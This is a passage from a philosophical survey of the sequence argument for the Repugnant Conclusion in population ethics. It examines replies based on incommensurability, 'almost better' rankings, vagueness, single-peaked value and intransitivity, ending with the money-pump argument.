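| Strauss | Bach | Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

The Strauss population ranks above the Bach population on the first two rankings. Kenny G ranks above Strauss on the first and third, and the army band ranks above Kenny G on the second and third. If two out of three counts as "almost all", each population is almost better than the one before it. But all three rankings put the army band below Bach, so the last population is worse than the first.

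This is a stronger version of Condorcet's voting paradox. If we leave out the army band and treat the three rankings as voters, different majorities prefer Strauss to Bach, Kenny G to Strauss, and Bach to Kenny G, although no single voter's preferences are circular. With the army band included, three successive majority votes lead the voters from Bach to an outcome they all like less.

Two out of three is a loose reading of "almost", but longer sequences allow a stricter one. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that for any number of populations, we can construct a set of rankings, one fewer than the number of populations, in which each population beats its predecessor on all the rankings but one. The standard sequence has 91 populations, so 89 of the 90 rankings favour each step, yet all 90 put the last population below the first. It is easy to mistake 89 out of 90 for unanimity. However, there is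 a limit to how strict "almost" can be. If there are infinitely many rankings and the ones that disagree have no weight at all, "almost better" becomes transitive and the paradox returns.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, ask how we should choose between a population and one that is almost better. If all but one of the permissible rankings favour the second, it seems plausible that we ought to choose it. The sequence argument could then be restated in terms of which population is more choiceworthy. Hájek and Rabinowicz can answer that we ought to prefer something only when every permissible ranking favours it. But then a single ranking that doesn't favour the second population, out of 90 or even a million, makes it permissible to refuse that population.

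The model doesn't get rid of sharp drops either. Hájek and Rabinowicz prove that any transitive and complete ranking that puts the last population below the first must contain a sharp drop, a step that no increase in numbers could make worthwhile. Incomplete rankings could avoid this, but Hájek and Rabinowicz suspect that such a ranking would represent someone undecided between complete rankings, which would themselves have sharp drops. So their claim that the last population is worse than the first implies that every permissible ranking has a sharp drop, and that it is a mistake to rank populations as the total view does. If the total view's ranking were also permissible, the first and last populations would merely be incommensurable.

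### When no number of extra people is enough

Incommensurability between two neighbouring populations blocks the sequence argument only if it persists however many people we add to the second. Otherwise a defender of the trade could make the second population better by enlarging it. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, conclude that in a typical sequence, where the first item is radically different in value from the last, the incommensurability has to be radical. They regard this as a significant drawback that earlier proposals had not acknowledged.

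Most incommensurability is not like this, because a large enough improvement to one option would make it better than the other. Thornley gives the example of two job contracts, and Chang says much the same of careers that are on a par, since one of them would become better if its salary rose far enough. The small-improvement test shows only that a small improvement isn't enough, and gives no reason to think that an unlimited one wouldn't be.

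Rabinowicz (2022) replies to this worry in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*. The chapter calls the incommensurability "persistent" and grants that it is highly atypical, but explains it by supposing that opposing preferences are both permissible. In the musical example, one permissible ranking places the threshold between Bach and Strauss, so it ranks the Bach listeners higher however many Strauss listeners there are. Another places the threshold later, so it ranks the Strauss listeners higher once there are enough of them. Adding people can increase the number of permissible rankings that place the larger population higher, making that population almost better, but it can never change the order in the first ranking.

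This explanation is in tension with what Parfit called the Simple View, which he also held. On that view, every life worth living adds value, and this value never diminishes and has no upper limit. Rabinowicz concludes that we have to give up the Simple View to avoid implausible implications. If each additional person at 48.8 adds as much value as the last, 10^100 of them add an enormous amount, and it is odd that they bring the population no closer to being better than 10^23 people at 51.3.

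Chang defends persistent parity in another way. Values have what Chang calls neighbourhoods, which are different ways something can be significant. "Vast numbers of people living at subsistence" might be one neighbourhood of social well-being, and "extremely large numbers of lower-class lives" another. If the neighbourhoods are on a par, so are the populations in them. Adding people to a vast population at subsistence leaves it in the same neighbourhood, so it remains on a par with its predecessor.

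Chang compares this to torture. Sixty-five years of excruciating pain would ruin a person's life, and so would seventy years of slightly less excruciating pain, so Chang thinks the extra five years are "swamped" and don't make the longer torture worse. Many people will think that five more years of torture matter a great deal even when a life is already ruined. For populations, the view implies that a billion people at subsistence are on a par with a billion and a hundred thousand people at the same level. Nobody loses anything when the extra people are added, so it is hard to see why the larger population isn't better. The claim also seems to conflict with Chang's argument against incomparability, which relied on P+ being better than P simply because it contains more people with the same quality of life.

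### Shortening lives

Parfit's imprecision comes from differences in quality, so Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, constructs a sequence in which quality stays the same. Each population is larger than the one before, and its members' lives are just as wonderful but slightly shorter. In the last population, each person lives for one minute of ecstasy. Fanciullo argues that the comparisons are precise because the lives differ only in length, and that each population is better than the one before because it contains more excellent life in total. So Parfit has to accept that enough one-minute lives are better than any population of full, excellent lives.

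Parfit might not mind this, since he found the Repugnant Conclusion much less repugnant when the lives were merely brief. But suppose each of these lives gained a hundred drab years, with the minute of ecstasy scattered across them. Fanciullo argues that this would make the population better because it adds something of value and takes nothing away, just as some mildly rewarding writing on the side makes a banker's career better. By transitivity, a vast number of people with a hundred years of muzak and potatoes and a minute of ecstasy would be better than ten billion excellent lives. Fanciullo calls this the Slightly Less Repugnant Conclusion and doubts that anyone who rejects the original could be comfortable with it.

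Parfit could deny that the shorter lives are precisely comparable with the longer ones, because even if quality stays the same, there is still a trade between how many people exist and how much each of them has. Fanciullo answers with pains of equal intensity. One person suffering for thirty seconds seems precisely as bad as three people suffering for ten seconds each, and one person suffering for fifteen seconds and another for ten seems precisely 1.2 times better than either. Fanciullo describes this as treating the people as mere vessels for pain. The argument is weak here because someone who thinks it matters how the good things in life are divided between people won't accept that only the total counts, and most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion think something like this.

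Another reply is that a minute is too short for friendship, understanding or achievement, so quality falls. Fanciullo suggests imagining each short life as a one-minute slice of an excellent life, including its memories. This helps if the best things in life are experiences, but not if they include actually having friends, since someone who exists for a minute and remembers a friendship has never had one.

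### Too many lines

Hájek and Rabinowicz's argument requires most permissible rankings to favour each step. In their example, each ranking draws one line, between music and muzak, so only one ranking disfavours each step. Hedden points out that if nothing in nature fixes where the line falls, nothing fixes how many lines there are either. We could also divide music into Mozart, Madonna and muzak, or into four or five kinds.

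With four populations there are three gaps in which to draw a line, and so eight ways of drawing lines. We have to exclude the one that draws no lines, because it makes every step an improvement and the last population the best. Of the remaining seven, four have a line in any given gap. On those four rankings, the next population is worse than the one before it, and on the other three it is better. So each population after the first is worse than its predecessor on a majority of rankings, the opposite of what Hájek and Rabinowicz need. Hedden proves this for sequences of any length by pairing each way of drawing lines with the one that has lines in exactly the other gaps.

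Hedden calls the result "almost worse", using the term for a bare majority. In the standard sequence, which has 90 gaps, that is a majority of one ranking out of about 10^27. This is practically an even split, and with an even split we would expect people to feel torn about every step. That undermines the explanation of why we judge the steps to be improvements. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow more reasonable rankings to have more weight, so they could give more weight to rankings with one line. But they also say that we should choose the weights to fit the value judgments we already accept. Weights chosen that way can't give us an independent reason to think that our judgments about the steps are nearly right.

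Hedden also doubts that there is an error to explain. People judge the early steps to be improvements, but near the bottom, where lives are already very mediocre, adding vast numbers of people at a slightly lower quality of life may well seem to make things worse. If value rises to a peak and then declines on every permissible ranking, the voting paradox can't arise. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences are transitive when every voter's preferences have a single peak along the same line. "Almost better" would then be transitive too, at least if it only requires being better on a majority of the permissible rankings.

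A comparison with metals supports Hedden's picture. In a series of metals, each could be ten times as resistant to crushing as the one before but only 95% as resistant to being pulled apart. The metals would seem to get stronger for a while and then weaker, until the last would come apart at a slight tug. Hardly anyone would say that the series contains one loss of resistance to pulling that no gain in resistance to crushing could make up for, while the losses on either side of it are easy to make up for. Hedden thinks a similar treatment of goodness would be attractive, but isn't sure that all these puzzles need the same solution. Defenders of thresholds can reply that a life can lose its last friendship, and nothing in the metals corresponds to that.

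### A clash with the Pareto principle

Arrhenius and Stefánsson agree that "almost better" improves on Parfit's reply to the sequence argument, but they object that it works much less well against the argument that adds people and then levels. That argument relies on two principles. Dominance Addition says that a population improves if we add lives worth living and make everyone else better off. Inequality Aversion says that levelling is an improvement when enough people are in the worst-off group. Hájek and Rabinowicz need a permissible ranking that rejects one of these principles. Arrhenius and Stefánsson add that the reason for rejecting it must not block the sequence argument by itself, as a critical level would, because incommensurability would then be redundant.

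If the dissenting ranking rejects Inequality Aversion, it must also reject Non-Elitism. There would then be some slight loss to one of the best-off people that gains at least as large to the worst-off would not quite make up for, however many of them gained. Arrhenius and Stefánsson find this too implausible.

If the ranking rejects Dominance Addition instead, the natural reason is a concern about inequality. But it has to be an extraordinarily strong concern, because it must outweigh any gain to the people at the top and any number of good lives added below them. Arrhenius and Stefánsson argue that anyone who allows preferences like this will face cases such as the following, where the figures are only illustrative:

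| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| Small and equal | 1 million people at 50 |
| Large and unequal | 1 million people at 60 and 1 million at 100 |
| Large and equal | 2 million people at 55 |

If it is permissible to care so much about equality that we prefer the small population to the unequal one, then the unequal one is not better than the small one. But the large equal population is better than the small one, since it has more people, all of them better off, and no inequality. If the unequal population were better than the large equal one, it would also be better than the small one, by transitivity. So the unequal population is not better than the large equal one, even though they are the same size and everyone in the unequal one is better off than anyone in the equal one. This violates the Pareto principle, on which a population is better than another of the same size if all its members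 are better off.

Even this may not deliver the verdict that Hájek and Rabinowicz want. Suppose we replace the original population with an equally large group of people who are much better off, plus a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. By Inequality Aversion, we can level this mixed population down, without making it worse, to an enormous one in which every life is barely worth living. If the mixed population is almost better than the original, so is the enormous one, which Hájek and Rabinowicz want to say is worse.

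Their best response is probably to reject Inequality Aversion and Non-Elitism. Each of their permissible rankings already has a threshold at which no gain in numbers makes up for a slight loss of quality. They could easily add that when one person falls below the threshold, no number of gains further down makes up for it. This keeps the Pareto principle, and because the rankings place the threshold at different levels, each such gain can still be almost an improvement. But it brings back Pummer's problem about lowering one person at a time, since a slight loss to one person again prevents an improvement, however many others benefit.

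### Is incommensurability doing any work?

Broome thinks the search for incommensurable populations began with a mistake, because the better boundary can level off above lives barely worth living even if the ranking is complete and sharp. He claims only that the sequence argument gives us no reason to think the true ranking is different.

This applies to persistent incommensurability too. Suppose that no number of people at level 48.8 is better than 10^23 people at 51.3. The boundary for those 10^23 people then never falls below 48.8. Populations below the boundary may be worse, equally good or incommensurable, but the sequence argument stops there because they are not better. The model of Hájek and Rabinowicz is an example, since each of their permissible rankings is complete and would block the argument on its own.

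Parfit wanted to do more than block the argument. He also wanted to avoid saying that a population is worse than one with far fewer people who are only slightly better off. If the ranking is complete, anyone who rejects the step from 51.3 to 48.8 has to say this, even when the larger population contains 10^100 people. If the two populations are incommensurable, they can say instead that it is permissible to prefer either, which is easier to accept. Broome's curve alone doesn't provide this answer. But on Hájek and Rabinowicz's account, it is permissible to prefer the 10^23 people because we may reasonably adopt a ranking on which no number of people at 48.8 would be as good. Anyone who finds that ranking unreasonable, whatever the numbers, has no reason to think the two populations are incommensurable.

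## Could the stopping point exist without a sharp location?

On Hájek and Rabinowicz's view, several rankings of populations are permissible, and each has a sharp drop in a different place. Vagueness could give a similar result without several permissible rankings. Some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and nobody can name the millimetre at which tallness begins. If "better" is vague in the same way, the trade could stop being worthwhile somewhere in the standard sequence, even though no particular step is clearly where it stops.

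### The paradox of the heap

A million grains of sand piled together make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it from being a heap. But if it never does, we can remove grains one at a time until only one is left, and that grain will still be a heap. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for heap. The usual diagnosis is that "heap" is vague, and that the premise about removing one grain seems obvious but isn't quite true.

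Comparisons can be vague too. Thomas (2021) gives the example of "hairier than" in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* One head may have more hairs and another a more even covering, and it can be unclear how much each matters, or whether a half-detached hair counts. It may be just as unclear how to weigh quality of life against the number of people.

Parfit thought sorites arguments were irrelevant to the sequence argument, because each step of a sorites argument supposedly makes no difference, while each step of the standard sequence supposedly makes the world better. Thomas answers by restating the sequence argument. In this version, a welfare level is "super" if some number of lives at that level would be better than the starting population, which in the standard sequence is ten billion people at level 100.

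1. Level 95 is super.
2. If a level is super, so is the level 5% below it.
3. Therefore level 0.99, which is ninety steps down, is super.

The last line is an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion. The second premise follows from the trading principle and transitivity, because if some population at level 60 is better than the first, some larger population at 57 is better still. Each step is now supposed to make no difference to whether a level is super, so Parfit's contrast disappears. In the 2016 thesis, Thomas explains that it helps to apply the test to levels instead of populations because neighbouring populations differ enormously in size, while neighbouring levels, like neighbouring heights, differ only slightly and in one respect.

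Temkin's subtler objection is that the sequence argument differs from a sorites argument. In a sorites argument, the collections of sand become less and less like heaps until they are no longer heaps, whereas the populations in the sequence get better and better until they are no longer better than the first. That is like destroying a heap by adding sand to it. Thomas replies that if "better" is vague, it isn't clearly true that every population is better than the one before. Along the sequence, the claim that a population is better than the first gets steadily further from being true, and this can happen even if no population is clearly worse than the one before it.

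### A sequence argument that vagueness does explain

Thomas then gives an argument of the same kind in which vagueness must be the problem. One pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has greater total intensity. Suppose the first pleasure lasts an hour at intensity 100, the second lasts two hours at 99, the third lasts four hours at 98, and so on until the last is extremely long and barely noticeable. A slight fall in intensity never seems to stop a pleasure from being ecstatic, so each pleasure seems to outdo the one before. "Outdoes" is transitive, so the last pleasure should outdo the first. But it can't, because it is never ecstatic.

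The claim that each pleasure outdoes the one before is true only if no slight fall in intensity turns an ecstatic pleasure into one that isn't ecstatic. So whatever is wrong with a sorites argument about "ecstatic" is also wrong with the argument that relies on this claim. Since that argument trades intensity for duration and relies on transitivity, an objection that applies to all sequence arguments can't show that vagueness is irrelevant to them. Thomas doesn't claim that "better" means "outdoes", and he leaves open whether vagueness is the best explanation in the case of populations.

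### Where the vague line could come from

Qizilbash proposed in 2005 that the stopping point is vague, adapting Griffin's idea that enough of one good can outrank any amount of another. If there is no exact point at which lives lose the higher good, there is no exact point at which the trade stops being worthwhile. Christopher Knapp defended a similar view in 2007.

Thomas describes a model that resembles both. Lives above a sufficiency level count as very good, and lives equally far below zero count as very bad. One population is better than another if its number of very good lives minus its number of very bad lives is higher, and total welfare breaks ties. Suppose that "sufficient" is vague, and that any line from level 20 to level 60 would be an acceptable way to make it precise. Wherever we draw the line in that range, every step of the standard sequence is an improvement except the one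 that crosses it.

Thomas offers this only as a toy model and is not optimistic about it as a theory of value. With the line at 20, the model implies that ten billion and one people just above it are better than ten billion people at level 100. Nebel's view avoids this result because it counts how much of the important goods each person has. These goods shade gradually into lesser things, so the boundary between lives with and without important goods can also be vague.

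### What happens to the premise

Theories of vagueness differ on what is wrong with the claim that if a level is super, so is the next one. Epistemicists hold that a vague word has an exact boundary that we cannot discover. On their view, the claim is false at one step, so the stopping point is sharp.

Supervaluationists hold that our use of a vague word does not fix a single boundary. They consider every acceptable way of making the word exact, or "sharpening". A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise borderline. In Thomas's model, a line between 20 and 60 makes the standard sequence fail at one step, from the tenth to the thirty-second, which gives 23 possibilities. If we give each the same weight, the results for the levels are as follows.

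| Steps taken | Welfare level | Sharpenings on which the level is super |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63.0 | 23 of 23 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 22 of 23 |
| 20 | 35.8 | 12 of 23 |
| 31 | 20.4 | 1 of 23 |
| 32 | 19.4 | 0 of 23 |

On every sharpening, some level is super and the next one isn't, so it is true that the sequence has a stopping point. But each of the 23 candidates is the stopping point on only one sharpening, so it isn't true of any particular population that it is the stopping point. Each step makes things better on at least 22 of the 23 sharpenings, but the last population is worse than the first on all of them.

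It seems odd that there can be a stopping point when it isn't true of any particular population that it is the stopping point. Thomas replies that supervaluationists already accept this about "tall". In a line of people, someone is the shortest tall person, but it isn't true of anyone in particular that they are that person. If this is a problem, it is a problem with supervaluationism, not with applying it to populations.

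Like "almost better", this explains why the premise is tempting, since each instance of it is nearly true. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington points out that reasoning from a few nearly true premises is fairly safe. If we combine three of the doubtful steps in the table, the conclusion still holds on at least 20 of the 23 sharpenings. We go badly wrong only when we combine many steps.

Smaller steps bring each premise closer to the truth. Dagher's sequence takes about 1.1 million trades to get from level 60 to level 20, so each doubtful trade fails on roughly one sharpening in a million. This fits the fact that people accept a trade more readily when the loss is smaller.

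On the Uehiro Centre's Practical Ethics blog, Pummer asks whether saying that each premise is 99% true is much better than saying that one is false. He notes that doubting only one premise wouldn't help, because the Repugnant Conclusion would then also be about 99% true, so the doubt has to be spread over many steps. A reader objected that one step in a hundred would then fail on average, and that this failure would have to be bad enough to cancel the 99 improvements. An unsigned reply asked why this should be so strange. The reader's point is correct, and Thomas's model contains such a failure, a step that leaves nobody with a very good life.

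Other theories of vagueness give up some of classical logic. Suppose claims can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and the degree to which a level is super falls smoothly along the sequence. Under the most common rules, "A and B" is only as true as the less true of the two, and the degree to which "not A" is true is 1 minus the degree to which A is true. If one level is super to degree 0.5 and the next to degree 0.49, the claim that the first is super and the second isn't is true to degree 0.5. The same claim is no truer of any other pair of adjacent levels, so the claim that there is a last super level is also only half true. On this view, we therefore don't have to accept that a stopping point exists.

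But this changes the rest of the argument too. Thomas points out that such theories usually give up principles as basic as "if P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R", so it is unclear what it means to say that "better than" is transitive. Simon Knutsson has shown that, in a common logic with degrees of truth, sequence arguments are valid on several strong versions of transitivity and invalid on weaker ones. Anyone who wants to block the argument this way has to explain why we should accept only a weaker version.

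### A single peak with no exact location

In Thomas's model, value starts rising again after the line, so even the last steps are improvements. Hedden doubts that people see the late steps that way, and suggests instead that value rises to one peak and then falls on every acceptable way of making "better" precise, but that the location of the peak varies among them. This would explain why we can't say at which step our judgement switches.

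The stopping point has no sharp location if the critical level is vague. Suppose that any critical level from 10 to 30 is acceptable. The standard sequence peaks after 23 steps, at level 30.7, if the critical level is 30, and after 44 steps, at level 10.5, if it is 10. So the first 23 steps are clearly improvements, every step after the 44th clearly makes things worse, and the steps in between are borderline. A ceiling on the value of numbers can also make the peak vague, if it is unclear how quickly extra lives lose value.

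Black's theorem then makes "better on most sharpenings" transitive, as it did for permissible rankings. If a sharpening ranks a late population above a middle one, its peak must come after the middle one. Value is therefore still rising from an early population to the middle one, so the sharpening also ranks the middle one above the early one. If a majority of sharpenings rank the late population above the middle one, that same majority therefore rank it above the early one.

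If the ninetieth and last step is an improvement under a sharpening with a single peak, then all the earlier steps are improvements under that sharpening too, and the last population is the best of all. Anyone who thinks that every sharpening has a single peak, and that the last population is clearly worse than the first, must therefore accept that the last step is not an improvement under any sharpening.

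Thomas grants that these claims conflict but doesn't find the single peak compelling. Each item seems better than the one before, and the first seems better than the last, so our intuitions suggest a circle rather than a line with one peak. The disagreement is partly about what people think of the late steps. If most people who understood the step from level 1.04 to level 0.99 judged it an improvement, Hedden would have to explain that judgment away, whereas Thomas would have more to explain if they judged it a change for the worse.

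### Metals, hair and careers

Hedden argues for the peak partly by comparing it with other concepts that combine several dimensions. Besides the metals that get stronger and then weaker, he imagines a line of men, each with ten times as many hairs as the one before, but only 95% as evenly distributed. The men become less bald for a while, but the last man, who has an astronomical number of hairs on a tiny patch of his crown, is balder than the first. In both examples, Hedden thinks there is a turning point with no exact location, and no single step at which a slight loss outweighs any gain.

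With some pairs of things we value, the more we have of one, the more of it we would give up for a fixed gain in the other. If a metal is very hard to pull apart, it can be worth giving up some of that strength to make it harder to crush, but not if the metal already pulls apart easily. Similarly, someone with much more theoretical than practical excellence may improve their life by trading some of the first for more of the second. Views on which extra lives matter less as the population grows treat the number of people and their quality of life in this way.

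Hedden treats the parallels as some evidence, not as proof. Strength and number of hairs cannot be negative, but some lives are worse than nothing. People within a population can also be better or worse off than one another. Because of these differences, Arrhenius's objections about adding people can arise for populations but not for metals.

Hedden tries to soften these objections by comparing populations with careers. Muhammad Ali's last fights were good by most boxers' standards, but his career would have been better without them. Miles Davis's career would have been better without his albums from the 1980s, though the same albums would have improved a lesser musician's career. A single bad album might have harmed his career less than many albums that were good but not great. If we judge populations the same way, it is less surprising that adding people with lives worth living can make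 the world worse, and the Sadistic Conclusion is easier to accept.

A population differs from a musician's career because each person has a point of view and an album doesn't. Hedden replies that each moment of a life also has a point of view, yet adding a mediocre year to the end of a wonderful life might make it worse. This reply only partly succeeds, because the mediocre year makes someone's life as a whole worse, whereas adding a stranger with a modestly good life makes nobody's life worse.

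### Does the jump remain?

Pummer accepts that we can restate the sequence argument as a sorites argument, but denies that the same answer works for both. Once we know how many grains there are and how they are arranged, there is nothing more to learn about whether they are a heap. "Heap" and "not a heap" are two ways of describing the same situation, so it isn't very puzzling if neither description is clearly right.

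If a doctor slowly anaesthetises a patient, it seems that at each moment the patient either is having some experience or isn't, even if we can't tell which. Pummer thinks that "better" is more like "conscious" than like "heap". Whether some number of people at a lower quality of life would be better than the first population can't just be a matter of whether the drop in quality is small enough. "Better" and "not better" describe two different ways things could be, so it would be much more puzzling than with "heap" if nothing settled which was the case.

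Thomas mentions a related argument by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield. If moral facts are robustly independent of us, moral vagueness can't come only from our words or our ignorance, so the world itself would have to be vague. Many philosophers doubt the world can be vague. But Thomas replies that moral vagueness seems commonplace whatever we think about sequence arguments. Someone who agrees with Thomas can accept Pummer's distinction and still think it is sometimes unsettled which of two populations is better.

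Pummer's other objection is that vagueness doesn't remove hypersensitivity, in which a slight difference makes a radical difference in value. Pummer considers the claim that, of a hundred worlds exactly alike in every natural respect, ninety-nine are very good and one is not good at all. This claim would be absurd, and adding that it is indeterminate which world is not good would make it no less absurd. Similarly, if it is indeterminate where in the sequence the jump in value occurs, the jump is less arbitrary but just as large.

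The comparison with sand fails here. If we make a nearly flat layer of sand vastly larger while keeping its shape, it becomes hardly any heapier, if at all. So when a slightly flatter layer is never heapier than the original, however much sand we add, the slight difference in flatness hasn't cancelled a huge gain. With good lives, a slight drop in quality would have to cancel a huge gain, at least if each extra life adds the same amount of value.

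Handfield and Rabinowicz object that the incommensurability would have to be radical, and their objection applies to vagueness too. In Thomas's model, the twentieth step takes everyone from level 37.7 to 35.8. On the sharpening that puts the line between these levels, no number of extra people makes up for the drop, so the comparison remains borderline however many we add.

Thomas suggests that the size of the jump should bother us less since the line is vague, and every vague word raises a similar problem. This reply is weak against Pummer. With "heap", one grain changes what we should call the pile but makes no enormous difference to how heapy it is. The model has a jump on every sharpening, so by the supervaluationist's own standard it is true that there is a jump. Vagueness helps people who think a line at exactly level 20 would be arbitrary, but it does little for those who can't believe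 there is such a jump.

It helps more on the views that give Hedden's curve a gradual peak. In the worked example with a ceiling on the value of numbers, no step near the peak involves a large loss, and the main thing left to explain is why the peak comes exactly where it does.

### Caring about a vague line

The philosopher Andrew Bacon argues that we shouldn't care about vague matters for their own sake. Suppose we know exactly how often two people meet, what they say to each other and how they feel, but it is still borderline whether they are friends. It seems strange to care enormously about whether the word applies. If Bacon is right, we shouldn't treat the difference between lives with friendship and lives without it as more important than any number of extra lives when the line between them is vague.

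Nebel could reply that ordinary morality gives great weight to vague distinctions. Autonomy and meaning, two of Nebel's candidates for important goods, have no exact boundaries. Thomas points out that personhood and happiness also have borderline cases. In one of his examples, destroying a one-day-old embryo would be better than cutting off his thumb. Adding one second to the embryo's age never seems to change this verdict, but few people would accept it for a 39-week-old foetus.

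These examples show that vague things can matter a great deal, but they don't show that a vague line can matter more than everything on one side of it. The importance of a developing foetus might grow gradually, as might the importance of a friendship as it deepens. Bacon can accept this, because we could care about the precise facts underlying the vague word. A lexical view needs something stronger, since on each sharpening the important goods run out completely at the line.

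### Coins that are heavier than average

Broome doubts that the resemblance to a heap is evidence of vagueness. He imagines a row of coins, each very slightly heavier than the next. Even the best available scales can't distinguish neighbouring coins, though they can distinguish the first from the last. It is plausible that if a coin is above the average weight, so is the next one. The first coin is above the average and the last isn't, so this has the form of a sorites argument. But "above the average weight" is exact, so there is a sharp cut somewhere in the row, even though we can't find it.

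Broome thinks that "super" could have a sharp boundary. If the better boundary for ten billion people at level 100 levels off at 50, the super levels are exactly those above 50. In the standard sequence, 51.3 is then super and 48.8 isn't, and the comparison isn't vague.

This is a problem for the claim, which Thomas cites in support of his view, that a predicate is vague if and only if we can use it to construct a sorites argument. Thomas had already accepted in the thesis that the form of the argument isn't enough, since a proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² has the same form and nothing is wrong with it. He thought the difference was that a sorites argument is paradoxical, whereas nobody finds the result about odd numbers unacceptable. But the argument about coins, like the one about heaps, leads to a false conclusion from premises that seem true, so it is a better counterexample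 than the proof.

We accept the premise about the coins because we can't tell neighbouring weights apart. In the sequence of populations, by contrast, we know exactly how far 48.8 is below 51.3, but we don't know where the boundary lies. Someone who thinks the boundary is sharp therefore has to explain what could put it at 50 instead of 49.9. That is easy to explain for the coins, because their weights fix the average.

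## Could every step be an improvement and the last population still be worse than the first?

Ceilings, critical levels and thresholds require us to reject at least one step of the standard sequence, while incommensurability and vagueness leave at least one step in doubt. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin suggested instead that every population could be better than the one before it and the last still worse than the first, because "better than" might not be transitive. Anyone who accepts this can keep the trading principle without exception and still reject the Repugnant Conclusion, and doesn't need a point where the trade stops being worthwhile.

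### Two questions about pain

The argument comes from cases about pain in a single life, like Temkin's sequence from torture to a hangnail. In one of Rachels's versions, quoted by Carlson, the pain lasts a hundred times as long at each step, from a year of excruciating agony to 10^50 years of mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, but the first seems worse than the last. Rachels (1998) grants that transitivity has great intuitive appeal but argues against it.

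In *Rethinking the Good*, a short overview of his 2012 book with the same title, Temkin (2014) describes how he gets audiences to make both judgements. He first asks whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. He then asks them to choose between two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of the worst torture imaginable, which a pill then makes the person forget. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. At one lecture to about forty people, everyone chose the shorter pain, and all but one chose the life without torture. Temkin estimates that more than 95% of the thousands of people he has asked answer each question this way.

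The answers conflict if "better than" is transitive, because a sequence of slightly milder and much longer pains can lead from the torture to the extra bite. Broome objects that such a sequence might never reach its end, but it will if each step reduces the pain by a fixed amount. Temkin points out that he never has to specify the intensity or duration of the pains in the first question, and infers that the answer holds for all of them. But people who hear a question without figures probably picture ordinary pains lasting days or months, so their answers are weak evidence about whether 10^50 years of a faint itch would be worse than 10^48 years of a slightly stronger one.

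### Close comparisons and distant ones

Temkin thinks a different principle guides each answer. On the First Standard View, a longer, milder pain is worse than a shorter, more intense one if the difference in intensity is small enough and the difference in duration is large enough. On the Second Standard View, a pain that ruins a significant part of a life is worse than a pain that hardly affects the life, for virtually any duration of the milder pain. For populations, the First Standard View corresponds to the trading principle and the Second to the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion.

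The philosopher Oscar Horta suggested that the two views contradict each other. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, denies this, because the first view applies only to comparisons between outcomes that are close in quality and the second only to comparisons between outcomes that are far apart. Temkin thinks "better than" may be like "is in love with", which isn't transitive.

This fits what he calls the Essentially Comparative View, on which the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. When we compare ten billion people at level 100 with a hundred billion at 95, the numbers matter, and the larger population is better. When we compare the same ten billion with 10^100 people at 0.99, the gap in quality is so great that the numbers no longer count. On the rival Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, so each population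 has a fixed place in a single ranking, and the ranking cannot be circular.

In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* (2008), Voorhoeve explains the same pattern of answers as a mistake. When two options are very similar in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by the other. They would then compare neighbouring pains by duration alone, ignoring the small difference in intensity, but could not ignore the difference between torture and a mosquito bite. Temkin also thinks people attend to different things in close and distant comparisons, but that this may reflect what really matters in each case. If Voorhoeve is right that it is a shortcut, the judgements about single steps are suspect, which weakens the case for the trading principle. Huemer's explanation, that our feelings don't keep pace with large numbers, instead gives reason to doubt the judgement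 about the two ends.

Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails, but he now thinks that was too strong. He now claims only that transitivity and the two Standard Views cannot all be true. He compares himself to a juggler who must drop one of several precious balls and keeps changing his mind about which. Giving up transitivity would be a serious loss, because expected utility theory assumes it, and much of economics and decision theory relies on expected utility theory.

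### Is "better" like "taller"?

Broome regards transitivity as a logical truth about comparatives. If "better" means "having more goodness", as "taller" means "having more height", it must be transitive too. Someone who says that all ninety steps are improvements and that the last population is worse than the first would then be misusing the word. Huemer points out that this argument assumes that how good something is depends on that thing alone, not on its relation to anything else.

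Temkin rejects that premise. He thinks the Essentially Comparative View is coherent, so its falsity can't follow from the meaning of "better". Nebel (2018) reports in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* that Temkin also allows that one sense of "better" is transitive as a matter of logic, but holds that another sense matters more, in which one outcome is better than another if we have most reason to prefer it. Huemer answers that a concept of this kind could exist, but that it isn't our concept of goodness. The appeal to language therefore doesn't settle much, because we can still ask, without using the word "better", whether we could have most reason to prefer each population to the one before it and also to prefer the first to the last.

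A different objection accepts that value depends on comparisons. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, considers a fine meal whose value depends partly on which other meals were available. This dependence alone doesn't make the ranking circular. Within a fixed set of options, each can have a definite value, and those values can form an ordinary ranking. The population at level 95 might be better than the first when only those two are possible. But if all 91 populations are possible, there is one ranking of them, and if it places the last below the first, at least one step isn't an improvement.

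Temkin acknowledges this reading, on which transitivity doesn't fail but merely doesn't apply when we combine judgements from different sets of options. He uses "non-transitive" for both possibilities, and thinks either would have serious consequences. The difference matters for the trading principle, because all ninety steps can be improvements, with every population available, only if transitivity fails.

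### Paying to go round in a circle

Economists often defend transitivity with the money pump. Suppose you will decide which population in the standard sequence exists, and you hold a ticket for the first. A dealer offers to exchange it for a ticket for the second population for one dollar. You think the second is much better, so you pay. After ninety such exchanges, you hold a ticket for 10^100 people at level 0.99 and have spent $90. The dealer now offers you the first ticket back for another dollar. You think the first population is better than the last, so you pay again. You are back where you started but $91 poorer, and the dealer can begin again.

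The loss at each step doesn't have to be money. Suppose each exchange gives one more person in the resulting world a headache. After 91 exchanges, each of which seemed to be an improvement, we are back to the original ten billion people, except that 91 of them have headaches.

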